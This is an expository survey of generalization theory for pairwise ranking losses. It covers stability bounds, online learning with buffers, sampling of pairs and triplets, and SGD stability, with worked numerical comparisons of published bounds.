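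λ(‖f‖² + ‖g‖² − 2‖h‖²) ≤ R̂(h) − R̂(f) + R̂ⁱ(h) − R̂ⁱ(g).

The left-hand side equals ½λ‖f − g‖². By convexity, R̂(h) is at most the average of R̂(f) and R̂(g), so R̂(h) − R̂(f) is at most R̂(g) − R̂(h). Hence

½λ‖f − g‖² ≤ [R̂(g) − R̂ⁱ(g)] − [R̂(h) − R̂ⁱ(h)].

All pairs without the replaced item cancel on the right-hand side, leaving n − 1 pairs with the old item and n − 1 with the new one, each with weight 2/(n(n − 1)). On each of these pairs, the scores of g and h differ by at most ½κ‖f − g‖ per item, so their losses differ by at most σκ‖f − g‖. The right-hand side is then at most 4σκ‖f − g‖/n. Dividing by ½λ‖f − g‖ gives ‖f − g‖ ≤ 8σκ/(λn), so the scores of f and g differ by at most 8σκ²/(λn) on any item.

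Using the midpoint makes the bound twice as large as it needs to be. Cortes and colleagues instead compare each minimizer with functions very close to it on the line between f and g, and doing the same here would give 4σκ²/(λn).

With 10,000 items, σ = κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, replacing one item changes 9,999 of the almost 50 million pairs and shifts any score by at most 0.008. The number of features affects this bound only through κ.

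### The bound in numbers

For the hinge loss max(0, |y − y′| − d), σ is 1. With γ = 1 the bound is

R(f) < R̂₁(f) + 32κ²/(λn) + (16κ²/λ + M)√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

For κ = M = 1 and δ = 5%, the terms added to the training loss are as follows.

| Items n | Penalty λ | 32κ²/(λn) | Last term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.416 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 3.941 | 3.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.394 | 0.39 |

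The second row is vacuous, because the risk cannot exceed 1. If the labels lie between 0 and 1, the average of |y − y′| over random pairs is at most ½. A model that gives every item the same score then has a risk of at most ¼, because a tie counts as half an error, and the worst ranking has a risk of at most ½. The added terms in the other two rows, 0.39 and 0.42, are therefore too large to show that the model has learned anything. Bringing the sum below 0.1 takes about 174,000 items for λ = 1 and 15.5 million for λ = 0.1.

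Bousquet and Elisseeff's corresponding bound for a support vector machine, which classifies single examples with a hinge loss, adds only 0.037 for 10,000 examples and κ = λ = 1. The part of the last term that depends on λ is 16 times as large for ranking. A factor of 8 comes from using pairs. Each item appears in 2/n of the terms in the empirical risk instead of 1/n, which doubles the bound, and the two scores in each pair double it again in deriving ν and once more in going from ν to β. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the midpoint.

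### The cost of a strong penalty

The dominant term in the hinge-loss bound is proportional to 1/(λ√n). If λ equals 1/√n, the term is about 39 for every n, so λ has to stay well above 1/√n. Reducing λ tenfold without weakening the guarantee requires a hundred times as many items.

Such a strong penalty limits how closely the model can fit the data. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that, to be stable in this sense, an algorithm must depart significantly from minimizing the empirical risk and accept a significant number of training errors in exchange for a simpler function.

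A ranking model can have a large hinge loss even if it makes no ordering errors. Suppose half of the items are positive, and one feature is 0.3 for positive items and −0.3 for negative ones. The other features are noise, and each item's feature vector has length 1, so κ = 1. A linear model trained on 10,000 items with the hinge loss learns a weight of about 0.15/λ for the useful feature, as long as λ is at least 0.09. Positive items then score about 0.09/λ higher than negative ones, and the model orders every pair correctly.

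With λ = 1, however, the score difference is only 0.09. The training loss R̂₁ is about 0.46, and the bound on the risk is about 0.87. With λ = 0.1, the difference is 0.9 and the training loss falls to 0.05, but the added terms rise to 3.97. Neither choice gives a guarantee for a model whose true risk is zero. A smaller γ does not help either. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.08, the training loss is practically zero, but the added terms are about 5.

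Agarwal and Niyogi also bound the excess risk within the space, for the loss that the algorithm minimizes. If f\* is the best function in the space, the excess risk is at most

λ‖f\*‖² + 32σ²κ²/(λn) + (16σ²κ²/λ + 2B)√(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

The first term measures how much the penalty worsens the fit, and it grows with λ while the others shrink. The terms balance when λ is of order n^(−1/4), which gives a bound of the same order. At that rate, cutting the excess risk tenfold takes 10,000 times as many items, compared with 100 times at the usual rate of 1/√n.

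This theorem assumes that the loss is convex in f and never exceeds B for any function f, but a convex function that is bounded on a whole vector space is constant. Considering only functions that the learner can return closes this gap. The zero function has an average hinge loss of at most M, so the minimizer satisfies λ‖f‖² ≤ M and has norm at most √(M/λ). On this smaller set, the loss is at most M + 2κ√(M/λ), which is small enough that the rate does not change. The hinge-loss bound in the table is unaffected because it uses the margin loss, which never exceeds M.

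The learner only returns functions with a norm of at most √(M/λ), and this set has a finite Rademacher complexity. Capacity bounds therefore apply to the set even when they do not apply to the whole space, as with the Gaussian kernel. This weakens one of Agarwal and Niyogi's arguments for stability, which is that capacity bounds do not apply to such spaces. For 10,000 items and λ = 0.1, the bound of Usunier and colleagues for such a set adds about 0.20, while the stability bound adds 3.97. It also only requires λ to be well above 1/n, instead of 1/√n. Much of the stability bound's weakness thus comes from its proof. For losses on single examples, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy gave a short proof of a much stronger bound in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2019).

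### Predicting the size of a preference

Cortes and colleagues wanted models to predict by how much people prefer one item to another. A film service, for example, might cut off its list of recommendations where the predicted preference drops sharply. Their main losses are

|(f(x′) − f(x)) − (y′ − y)|

and its square. The learner minimizes ‖f‖² + C times the average loss, so C plays the role of 1/λ.

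The squared loss is efficient to compute because its average over all pairs is twice the variance of the prediction errors f(x) − y across the items. This reduces the sum over n² pairs to a sum over n items, so training takes no more computation than ordinary kernel regression. On one set of film ratings, the squared-loss method's mean squared difference was about 2.0, compared with 12.9 to 21.4 for RankBoost. But RankBoost learns only the order of the items, so this comparison does not show which method ranks better.

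Cortes and colleagues' stability result, β = 4σ²κ²/(λn), leads to bounds of the same form as those for the hinge loss. However, they assume that |f(x) − y| ≤ M for every function in the class and every item. Agarwal and Niyogi object that no reproducing kernel Hilbert space satisfies this condition. Such a space contains every multiple of each of its functions, so the prediction errors have no upper limit. The results as stated therefore do not cover the algorithms that Cortes and colleagues propose.

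For the absolute loss, σ is 1 with or without the assumption, and only the upper limit on the loss needs correcting. For the squared loss, Cortes and colleagues use σ = 4M, so the stability result also depends on the assumption. Agarwal and Niyogi suggest considering only functions that the learner can return, as they do for their own squared ranking loss. But M is then no longer constant. If the labels lie between 0 and L, M can be as large as L(1 + κ/√λ). The main term of the bound then grows as 1/λ² when λ is small, and λ has to stay well above n^(−1/4).

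Agarwal and Niyogi's own bound for the squared loss is somewhat better, because it uses score stability and the margin loss. It grows as λ^(−3/2), so λ must be well above n^(−1/3) for the bound to be small. Even with 10,000 items and κ = M = λ = 1, it adds about 2.4.

The paper by Cortes and colleagues also contains two slips. It defines β by leaving out an item, but the proof replaces one. Replacing an item can change the loss by 2β, so the stability terms should be twice as large. The paper also gives C ≫ 1/√n as the condition for a useful bound, but a bound that grows with C/√n is useful only when C is well below √n.

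Cortes and colleagues also implicitly assume that an item's description determines its label, whereas Agarwal and Niyogi allow two items with the same description to have different labels.

### When only some pairs have labels

Agarwal and Niyogi extend their theorem to a random subset of N pairs, chosen independently of the items. If N is at least n^s for some s > 1, the gap is at most

2β + √(½ · [4nβ² + 8Bβ + 2B²/(n − 1) + B²/n^(s−1)] · ln(2/δ)).

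They conclude that the effective sample size is proportional to N/n, the number of pairs per item. For 1,000 items and 5,000 comparisons, that ratio is only 5, so the bound allows a gap of 0.61 for B = 1 and δ = 5%, even if β is zero.

This is far too pessimistic when the comparisons are spread evenly. An item with dᵢ comparisons can change the empirical risk of a fixed model by at most Bdᵢ/N, so McDiarmid's inequality depends on the sum of the dᵢ². The proof bounds this sum with a general inequality for graphs, which must cover cases where a few items appear in most of the comparisons. If every item has the same number of comparisons, dᵢ/N is exactly 2/n, as it is when the data include all pairs. The original theorem then holds unchanged, as does the derivation of ν = 8σκ²/(λn), which also depends on dᵢ/N. With 1,000 items, ten comparisons per item therefore give the same stability guarantee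 as all 999.

The extension also assumes that the two items determine the preference between them. People who judge pairs directly can disagree about the same two items, so the preference is random. In 2009, Agarwal and Niyogi knew of no generalization bounds for a learner that receives such random preferences for all pairs of its items.

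## Online learning and sampled pairs, 2012–2026

Training on all pairs takes too much computation for large data sets, so many learners use only some of them. An online learner takes the items one at a time and compares each new item with a few earlier ones. A learner with a fixed data set can instead draw a random sample of pairs. In both cases the guarantee depends on how many pairs the learner uses and how it chooses them.

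### Why the online loss can be too low

In the basic online setting, the learner still compares each new item with all earlier ones. After t − 1 items it has a model f_{t−1}. When the next item Z_t arrives, the online loss is

M_t = 1/(t − 1) · Σ ℓ(f_{t−1}; Z_t, Zⱼ), with the sum over all j < t,

and the learner then updates the model.

For losses on single items, such a procedure needs no measure of capacity. The new item is independent of f_{t−1}, so the expected loss on it, given the past, is R(f_{t−1}). The differences between risk and loss therefore form a martingale difference sequence, meaning each has expectation zero given the past. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences. For any learner and a loss between 0 and 1, the models' average risk exceeds their average online loss by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ.

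For pairs this argument fails, because only Z_t is new. f_{t−1} was trained on the earlier items, so it may do unusually well on pairs that contain them. Suppose the relevance of documents is uniform between 0 and 1, and a learner memorizes the relevance of every document it has seen and gives all unseen documents a score of ½. Two unseen documents tie, which counts as half an error, so the population risk is 50%. But the learner misorders a new document and an old one of relevance y with probability min(y, 1 − y), which averages 25%. The online loss therefore stays at about half the population risk, however many documents arrive. A bound for pairs has to exclude such learners by limiting the capacity of the hypothesis class.

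### Bounds for the online learner

Wang, Khardon and colleagues (2013), in *Online Learning with Pairwise Loss Functions*, repaired the argument by splitting the gap at each step into two parts:

R(f_{t−1}) − M_t = [R(f_{t−1}) − E_t M_t] + [E_t M_t − M_t],

where E_t averages over the new item and holds the past fixed. The second bracket is a martingale difference, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies. The first bracket compares the model's performance against past items with its performance against fresh ones. To bound it, the proof introduces ghost copies of the past items, applies McDiarmid's inequality to one model at a time, and covers the class with small balls of similar models.

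The proof has to leave out the first cn models, for some constant c between 0 and 1. The second item, for instance, has only one earlier item to compare with, and the chance of a large deviation at that step doesn't shrink as n grows. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most L per unit of the prediction, the average risk of the remaining models exceeds their average online loss by ε or more with probability at most

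[2𝒩(ε/(16L)) + 1] · n · exp(−(cn − 1)ε²/64),

for large enough n. Here 𝒩(η) is the number of balls of radius η that cover the class. For linear models with d features, this gives a gap of order √(d ln n/n).

Kar, Sriperumbudur and colleagues replaced the covering numbers with Rademacher complexity in *On the Generalization Ability of Online Learning Algorithms for Pairwise Loss Functions*. Swapping items with their ghosts fails here for the same reason as before, so they first average over the new item. The bracket for a past item Zⱼ then becomes

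E_Z ℓ(f; Z, Zⱼ) − E_Z ℓ(f; Z, Z′ⱼ),

which contains only one real item and its ghost. Exchanging them reverses its sign, so the proof can insert a random sign for each past item. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average R(f_{t−1}) ≤ average M_t + (2/(n − 1)) · Σ Rad_t + 3√(ln(n/δ)/(n − 1)).

The sum runs from t = 1 to n − 1, and Rad_t is the complexity of the losses on t pairs that all share one random item. This bound covers all the models, including the early ones.

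The improvement can be large. Take a linear ranking model with feature vectors of length at most 1, weight vectors of length at most ½, and L = 1. The Rademacher bound requires about 22,000 items to limit the gap to 0.1 with δ = 5%, regardless of the number of features. The covering-number bound requires about 960,000 items for ten features if it leaves out half of the models, and more for each additional feature.

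To turn these results into a guarantee for one trained model, we need a bound on the learner's regret, the amount by which its total online loss exceeds that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Regret bounds hold for any sequence of items, random or not. For a convex loss, projected gradient descent has regret of order √n, or 1/√n per item. Combined with the bounds above, this limits the models' average excess risk over the best model in the class. Averaging the models' parameters then gives a single model whose risk is no higher than their average risk. For non-convex losses, Wang and colleagues test each model on the items that arrived after it and select the model with the lowest total of test loss and a penalty that is larger for models with fewer test items.

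The resulting excess risk is of order √(ln n/n) for a class of bounded linear models. Kar and colleagues improve this to 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, if the loss includes a strongly convex penalty such as λ‖f‖² and the regret grows only as ln n. This faster rate applies to the penalized risk, and the bound grows as λ shrinks, so it doesn't guarantee a 1/n rate for the unpenalized loss.

### Keeping only a few earlier items

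Comparing each of n items with all earlier ones takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. In practice, online learners keep a buffer of s items and compare each new item only with those. For a million items and s = 100, this takes about 100 million comparisons instead of 500 billion. The buffer may hold the s most recent items or a random sample of all past items, which reservoir sampling keeps up to date.

Kar and colleagues prove that the average excess risk is at most the average regret on the buffer comparisons plus a term of order

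(C + √(ln(n/δ)))/√s,

where C depends on the class. With a strongly convex penalty and logarithmic regret, the bound improves to order 1/s, apart from logarithms. Their result covers both kinds of buffer, as long as the decision to keep an item depends only on its position in the stream and not on its content. Wang and colleagues had proved a similar result for buffers of the most recent items. In both analyses, s must grow faster than ln n for the error to vanish. For a million items and δ = 5%, √(ln(n/δ)/s) is 0.41 for s = 100 and 0.04 for s = 10,000, even before multiplying by the unspecified constant.

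For a fixed model, the buffer size s has little effect on the worst-case bound. If each of n items is compared with the s before it, there are about sn comparisons, and each item appears in about 2s of them. The effective sample size is therefore about sn/(2s) = n/2. Bounds for online learning depend on s because the learner can adapt its model to the items in the buffer.

Both papers left open whether a constant buffer size could be enough. Low regret on the buffer comparisons is not enough by itself. Suppose 60% of items are of kind A and 40% of kind B, and the loss on a pair is the average of two item contributions. Under model f, an A contributes 0 and a B contributes 1, so f has risk 0.4. Under model g, an A contributes 1 and a B contributes 0, so g has risk 0.6. A learner with a buffer of one item uses f after every A and g after every B. Its average online loss is 0.24, lower than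 either fixed model's, so its regret is negative. But its average risk is 0.48, and the excess of 0.08 over f never shrinks. A guarantee for constant s therefore has to use some property of the algorithm. Gradient descent with small steps is a natural candidate because no single item changes the model much, which is also why stability bounds suit it.

Reservoir sampling can create a related problem in proofs. Zhao and colleagues claimed in 2011 that, for their AUC algorithm, the expected loss on the buffer equals the loss on all past items. Kar and colleagues point out that this holds only if the model does not depend on which items are in the buffer, but the algorithm learns from those items. They propose a buffer in which the t-th item replaces each stored item independently with probability 1/t. The buffer then holds s independent draws from the past, and their algorithm's average regret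 over all pairs is of order √(ln(n/δ)/s) + 1/√n. In tests on 18 data sets, with up to 20,000 training items each, their algorithm performed about as well as the earlier one, and slightly better in some cases with small buffers.

All these results assume independent items, but items in a stream may form a Markov chain, in which each item depends on the one before. Wang and colleagues suggest extending the theory to stationary mixing sequences, whose distribution stays the same over time and whose distant items are almost independent. The choice of buffer would then matter more. If dependence lasts for about 50 steps in a stream of 10,000 items, only 1% of all pairs are that close together. A buffer of the 50 most recent items would produce only such pairs, so even a fixed model's online loss could be biased. A random sample of past items would mostly avoid this bias.

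### The variance of a random sample of pairs

If all the items are available from the start, the learner can sample pairs directly. The average loss over these pairs is an incomplete U-statistic, an idea from a 1976 paper by Blom. In *Scaling-up Empirical Risk Minimization* (2015), Clémençon, Bellet and Colin analyzed learners that minimize this average.

Suppose we draw N pairs with replacement from the n(n − 1)/2 available, and let Ũ be a fixed model's average loss on them. Once the items are given, the draws are independent, and each has the all-pairs average U as its expectation. Sampling therefore adds the variance of the losses across the available pairs, divided by N. The expected value of that variance is ζ₂ − Var U, since ζ₂ is the total variance of one pair's loss and Var U is the part that all the pairs have in common. Hence

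Var Ũ = Var U + (ζ₂ − Var U)/N.

For large n, Var U is about 4ζ₁/n, so if N is a fixed multiple of n, both terms shrink as 1/n. Sampling more pairs reduces only the second term.

The table shows how much the sampling method matters. It gives the effective sample size by variance for three ways of choosing about the same number of pairs from 1,000 documents, again with ζ₁ = 0.03 and ζ₂ = 0.20.

| Number of pairs | Random pairs | Pairs spread evenly over the documents | All pairs from a random subset of documents |
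|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 385 | 500 | 50 |
| About 1,000 | 625 | 769 | 71 |
| About 5,000 | 1,248 | 1,351 | 163 |
| All 499,500 | – | 1,663 | 1,663 |

With 5,000 random pairs, or 1% of the total, the average has three quarters of the effective sample size of all pairs. Forming all pairs from a subset of 100 documents takes the same amount of computation but ignores the other 900 documents.

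With 500 pairs each, disjoint pairs have a smaller variance than random pairs, because a random sample includes some documents several times and omits others. Random sampling needs about 715 pairs to achieve a smaller variance than the 500 disjoint pairs. In the worst case for overlap, when each pair's loss is a sum of two item contributions, its variance is never smaller. If a company can choose which documents people compare, spreading the comparisons evenly across documents is better for every number of comparisons in the table.

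### Learning from the sampled pairs

For a learned model, Clémençon and colleagues split the error in the same way. Given the items, the sampled losses are independent, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference between Ũ and U for one model. A class of VC dimension V can produce at most (1 + n(n − 1)/2)^V different patterns of errors on the available pairs, so a bound for all patterns at once costs only a logarithmic factor. Adding the all-pairs bound, with k = ⌊n/2⌋ and a loss between 0 and 1, the largest difference between Ũ and the population risk over the class is at most

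2√(2V ln(1 + k)/k) + √(ln(2/δ)/k) + √(2[V ln(1 + n(n − 1)/2) + ln(4/δ)]/N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. If N is proportional to n, the rate is √(ln n/n), as it is for all pairs. Using all pairs from a random subset of about √n items takes a similar number of comparisons but gives a rate of only about n^(−1/4).

For a million items, V = 10 and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.048 with all 500 billion pairs and 0.072 with a million sampled pairs. The second bound is only 1.5 times as large, though it uses one pair in 500,000. But the all-pairs bound comes from Hoeffding's averaging over disjoint pairs, so 500,000 disjoint pairs would also give 0.048. The theorem therefore shows that random pairs are far better than a subset of items, but not that they are better than disjoint pairs, although the variance formula suggests that they often are.

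Clémençon and colleagues prove that sampling on the order of n^(2/(2−α)) pairs is enough to reach the fast ranking rate n^(−1/(2−α)), where α is the exponent in the variance condition, if the class is finite and contains the optimal rule. That is n^(4/3) pairs for α = ½, but n² for α = 1, which is the same order as using every pair.

This requirement is probably too strict, because it makes the sampling error as small as the target rate for every rule. Rules close to the optimum agree with it on most pairs, so their sampling error is smaller. In bipartite ranking with a bounded density of η(X), a rule with excess risk Λ disagrees with the optimum on a share of pairs of order at most √Λ. The sampling error of the difference in risk between the two is then of order √(√Λ/N). For Λ = 1/n, this is no larger than Λ once N reaches about n^(3/2). With 1,000 items, the earlier rule that reversed the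 order within ten bands has about a 13% chance of looking better than the optimum on 5,000 random pairs and a 3% to 4% chance on 30,000 (by the normal approximation), compared with about 1% on all pairs.

Fast rates also exist for other pairwise losses. In *On Pairwise Quantile Regression*, Therezien, Clémençon and colleagues (2026) predict quantiles of a similarity score between two items, such as the value that the score for two face photographs falls below 99% of the time. For the quantile τ, the pinball loss is the gap between the score and the prediction, multiplied by τ if the score is above the prediction and by 1 − τ if it is below. Minimizing this loss over all pairs gives an excess risk of order 1/n under what they describe as mild conditions on the distribution of the scores given the items' features. The general sampling bound does not guarantee this rate for a learner that samples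 only n pairs, because its error is of order 1/√n.

In metric learning experiments by Clémençon and colleagues, random pairs also worked better than all pairs from a subset of items. On 50,000 synthetic examples, they came within 5% of the lowest possible risk with 1,225 random pairs. To do the same with a subset, they needed more than 80 items, or over 3,160 pairs, and about twice the training time. Random pairs also gave less variable results and did better on images of handwritten digits. When they trained on the digits by stochastic gradient descent, drawing a fresh batch at each of 10,000 steps, random pairs gave a lower test risk at every batch size they tried.

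### Sampling some pairs more often than others

If a few pairs account for most of the loss, equal sampling will often miss them. Davy, Clémençon and Laclau (2026), in *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization*, adapt a remedy from survey statistics. Each pair i, j enters the sample with its own probability πᵢⱼ, and the learner divides its loss by πᵢⱼ. The resulting estimate,

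(2/(n(n − 1))) · Σ ℓ(f; Zᵢ, Zⱼ)/πᵢⱼ, with the sum over the sampled pairs,

is unbiased for the all-pairs average. The variance is smallest if πᵢⱼ is proportional to the root mean square loss that one would expect from whatever cheap information is available about the pair.

They compare several sampling schemes. Poisson sampling includes each pair independently with its own probability, so the number of sampled pairs varies. Bernoulli sampling is the special case where these probabilities are equal. Rejective sampling is Poisson sampling conditioned on a fixed number of pairs, and with equal probabilities it is simple random sampling without replacement. The table shows how many times smaller the variance became when they sampled about n pairs from each data set.

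| Data set | Items | Correlation of the cheap information with the loss | Informed vs. equal, Poisson | Informed vs. equal, fixed size | Equal sampling of pairs vs. items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (film ratings) | 1,683 | 0.51 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 42.0 |
| Cora (linked research papers) | 2,708 | 0.36 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 40.2 |
| LFW (face photographs) | 13,233 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 76.8 |

The easily obtained information was popularity and average rating for films, a low-dimensional summary of features and the number of common neighbors for papers, and visual attributes for faces. In a synthetic task, 0.9% of the pairs produced 93% of the risk, and the correlation was 0.97. Informed sampling reduced the variance in this task 64-fold with Poisson sampling and 105-fold with a fixed sample size.

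These ratios measure only the sampling error on a fixed data set. The variance from having a limited number of items remains. In the example with 1,000 documents and 1,000 random pairs, dividing the sampling part of the variance by 2.4 would reduce the total by only about 36%.

Davy and colleagues attribute the large gains from sampling pairs instead of items to the uneven distribution of the loss. Their measurements do not fit this well, because the loss varies least, relative to its mean, on the face photographs (LFW), where the gain is largest. Another possible explanation, based on Hoeffding's formula, is that shared items multiply the variance by a larger factor when the subset is larger. A subset needs about √(2n) items to form n pairs, which is 163 for LFW, 74 for Cora and 58 for MovieLens.

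They also prove that a learner needs only cn sampled pairs, for a constant c, to reach an excess risk of order 1/√n. The smallest πᵢⱼ is treated as a constant in this result, but with cn pairs it is at most 2c/(n − 1), so it cannot stay constant as n grows. If all the probabilities are within a constant factor of each other, this dependence on n worsens the bound by only a logarithmic factor for models with a fixed number of parameters.

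A more serious limitation is that the bound shows no benefit from informed sampling. It depends on

V = M² · Σ (1/πᵢⱼ − 1),

where M is the largest possible loss and the sum covers all pairs. The paper claims that informative probabilities make V smaller than equal ones do. For a given expected number of pairs, however, the sum of the reciprocals is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. If half of the pairs are three times as likely to enter the sample as the other half, V rises by about a third. The proof replaces every loss with its maximum M and so loses the information that made unequal sampling useful. The conclusion of the paper does acknowledge that sharper learning bounds that account for the smaller variance are still missing.

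The training experiments on the Cora and LFW data give more direct evidence. With 2,000 pairs per pass over 150 passes, both Poisson and Bernoulli sampling came close to the loss reached by training on all pairs. A method that favored difficult pairs without dividing by their probabilities leveled off at a higher loss, because it minimized an average weighted toward those pairs. On LFW, informed sampling matched the false acceptance rate of full training after about 900,000 pairs, while full training used about 80 million.

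### Triplets and larger tuples

Contrastive learning often uses training examples with more than two items. A triplet, for instance, might contain two photographs of the same person and one of somebody else, and the model should place the first two closer to each other than to the third. The same photograph can appear in many triplets, which makes them dependent in the same way as pairs that share an item.

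The theorem of Clémençon and colleagues covers such tuples. For losses on d items from one sample, ⌊n/d⌋ replaces ⌊n/2⌋, as in Hoeffding's inequality. If the items come from separate groups, the group that runs out first limits the number of disjoint tuples. With 100 photographs of one person and 10,000 of other people, there are 49.5 million triplets with two photographs of that person and one of somebody else. Only 50 of them can be disjoint, so the bound is no better than for 50 independent triplets. Sampling a number of triplets proportional to the number of items again preserves the rate, but sampling more triplets cannot make up for the shortage of photographs of that person.

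## Sharper stability bounds and stochastic gradient descent, 2019–2025

Agarwal and Niyogi's stability bound for n training items contains a term of order √n·β, where β is the most that replacing one training item can change the loss on any test pair. For regularized ranking with λ = 1/√n, the choice that gives the best rates for learning from single examples, this term does not shrink as n grows. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Pairwise Learning* (Lei, Ledent and Kloft, 2020) reduced the term to order β log n. Around the same time, several groups used stability to analyze stochastic gradient descent, which trains a model in many small steps, each using a few pairs.

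### Why the factor √n is avoidable

The older proof applies McDiarmid's inequality to the whole gap between population and empirical risk. Changing any one of the n items can move this gap by up to 2β through its effect on the model, so the inequality gives a deviation bound of order √n·β.

Lei and colleagues first separate the model from the pair on which they measure its loss. For every training pair Zᵢ, Zⱼ, let fⁱʲ be the model that the algorithm learns when ghost items take the places of these two. Using fⁱʲ instead of f changes the gap by at most 4β. What remains is the average over all pairs, and over the ghost items, of R(fⁱʲ) − ℓ(fⁱʲ; Zᵢ, Zⱼ). With Z for a random partner, one can write this difference as

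[R(fⁱʲ) − E_Z ℓ(fⁱʲ; Zᵢ, Z)] + [E_Z ℓ(fⁱʲ; Zᵢ, Z) − ℓ(fⁱʲ; Zᵢ, Zⱼ)].

Because fⁱʲ does not depend on Zᵢ or Zⱼ, the left bracket averages to zero over Zᵢ and the right bracket over Zⱼ.

Now hold item i fixed and call the right bracket gⱼ. There are n − 1 such terms, one for each partner j. Replacing any third item k affects gⱼ only through the model, so it changes gⱼ by at most 2β. Write E_k for the average over item k alone. Then

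E[gⱼ g_k] = E[(gⱼ − E_k gⱼ)(g_k − Eⱼ g_k)],

because all the other products average to zero. Neither factor on the right can exceed 2β in size, so the covariance of gⱼ and g_k is at most 4β². If the loss lies between 0 and M, the average of the n − 1 terms has a variance of at most M²/(n − 1) + 4β², and its standard deviation is at most M/√(n − 1) + 2β. The factor √n in front of β has disappeared. McDiarmid's inequality misses this because it takes into account only how far each item can move the gap, and not that every gⱼ averages to zero over its own item.

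A bound that holds with high probability needs more than the variance. For this step, Lei and colleagues use an inequality that Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy had proved for sums of exactly such terms. Its proof merges the terms into blocks that double in size, and each of the roughly log₂ n levels contributes an amount of order β. Applying the inequality for each fixed i and averaging over i gives, for δ < 1/e and with probability at least 1 − δ,

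|R(f) − R̂(f)| ≤ 4β + 12√2·e·M·√(ln(e/δ)/(n − 1)) + 48√6·e·β·⌈log₂(n − 1)⌉·ln(e/δ).

Here ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. M only has to bound each test pair's average loss over training sets, so the loss itself can be unbounded.

### Better rates

Adding the error introduced by the penalty, which is of order λ, to the bound on the gap gives a bound on the excess risk within the class. In the older analysis, this bound was of order n^(−1/4). In the new one, the β-term is only of order log n/(λn), so λ can be as small as 1/√n, which gives a bound of order log n/√n. Lei and colleagues also show that no method can improve on 1/√n for convex pairwise losses in general.

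The norm of the learned function can grow as 1/√λ, and the hinge and logistic losses can grow with it. With λ = 1/√n, the bound M on the loss would then be of order n^(1/4), and the term M/√n would bring the rate back to n^(−1/4). To avoid this, Lei and colleagues apply their theorem to the difference between the learned model's loss and that of f°, the minimizer of the penalized population risk. The expected squared distance between the two models is at most 4β/λ, which stays bounded when both β and λ are of order 1/√n. The remaining condition, that the loss of f° has bounded variance, is mild.

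### Worse constants

In both bounds β appears multiplied by a factor that depends on n. The table gives this factor for δ = 5%.

| Items n | Factor in the 2009 bound | Factor in the 2020 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 250 | 17,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,450 | 25,500 |
| 100,000,000 | 24,500 | 34,500 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 245,000 | 43,400 |

The new factor becomes smaller than the old one at about 210 million items, but even then the bound is uninformative for a weak penalty. With λ = 1/√n, κ = 1 and the hinge-type loss from the earlier examples, β is 16/√n, and the new β-term falls below 1 only at about 700 billion items. The term with M is also larger than before, at 92M/√n instead of 2.4B/√n, so for M = 1 it alone exceeds 0.9 at 10,000 items.

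Neither the stability bound of Lei and colleagues nor the Rademacher bound of Usunier and colleagues for functions of limited norm depends on the number of features, although Lei and colleagues present this property as making their bound also an improvement on capacity bounds. With 10,000 items and λ = 0.1, as in the earlier comparison, the Rademacher bound adds 0.20 to the training loss, while the new stability bound adds more than 280. The 2020 theorem is therefore a result about rates. It shows that stability is not inherently weaker than other methods, but it gives no usable guarantee for data sets of ordinary size.

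### Replacing two items at once

The constants are much smaller for the expected gap. Lei and colleagues define on-average stability by replacing both items of a training pair and measuring how much the loss on that pair rises. An algorithm is γ-on-average stable if

E[ℓ(fⁱʲ; Zᵢ, Zⱼ) − ℓ(f; Zᵢ, Zⱼ)] ≤ γ

on average over all pairs. The expected gap is then at most γ. Since fⁱʲ has never seen Zᵢ or Zⱼ, its expected loss on them is simply the expected population risk.

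On-average stability is especially useful for smooth losses, whose gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance between two models. If such a loss is never negative, its squared gradient is at most 2H times the loss. Pairs that the model already handles well therefore exert little pull on it, and replacing their items changes little. For a convex loss with penalty λ‖f‖² and λn ≥ 4H, this leads to

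expected gap ≤ [32H/(λn) + 256H²/(λn)²] · E R̂(f).

The bound is proportional to the training loss. With a suitable λ, the expected excess risk is of order √(R\*/n) + 1/n, where R\* is now the lowest risk in the class. In the low-noise case, where some model in the class has a risk of order 1/n, the rate improves from 1/√n to 1/n.

The bounds are also numerically smaller. For a linear ranking model with the logistic loss and feature vectors of length at most 1, H is 1. The training loss can't exceed log 2, because a model that gives every item the same score achieves that. With a million items and λ = 0.01, the expected gap is at most 0.0022. The same theorem limits the expected excess of the penalized risk to 0.0022. Since this excess is never negative, it is below 0.044 with probability at least 95%, by Markov's inequality. For the same n and λ, the β-terms alone are 3.9 in the 2009 bound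 and 41 in the 2020 bound. Markov's inequality is loose at high confidence, though, and at 99.9% its threshold rises to 2.2.

### How one item affects gradient descent

The bounds so far apply to a learner that finds the exact minimum of its penalized risk. In practice, training stops after a certain number of steps, and the resulting model depends on the path training took. Each step of stochastic gradient descent draws a random training pair and subtracts η times the gradient of the loss on that pair from the model's parameter vector w. The step size η is unrelated to the function η(x) from bipartite ranking.

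To measure stability, imagine two runs with the same random choices on data sets that differ in one item. If the loss is convex and smooth and η is at most 2/H, a step on the same pair never moves the two models farther apart. Only a step on a pair with the replaced item can do so, and by at most 2ηG, where G limits how much the loss changes per unit of distance. A random pair contains the item with probability 2/n. After T steps, the expected distance between the models is therefore at most 4GTη/n, which gives

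β ≤ 4G²Tη/n.

This β is an average over the random choices, and the expected gap is at most 2β.

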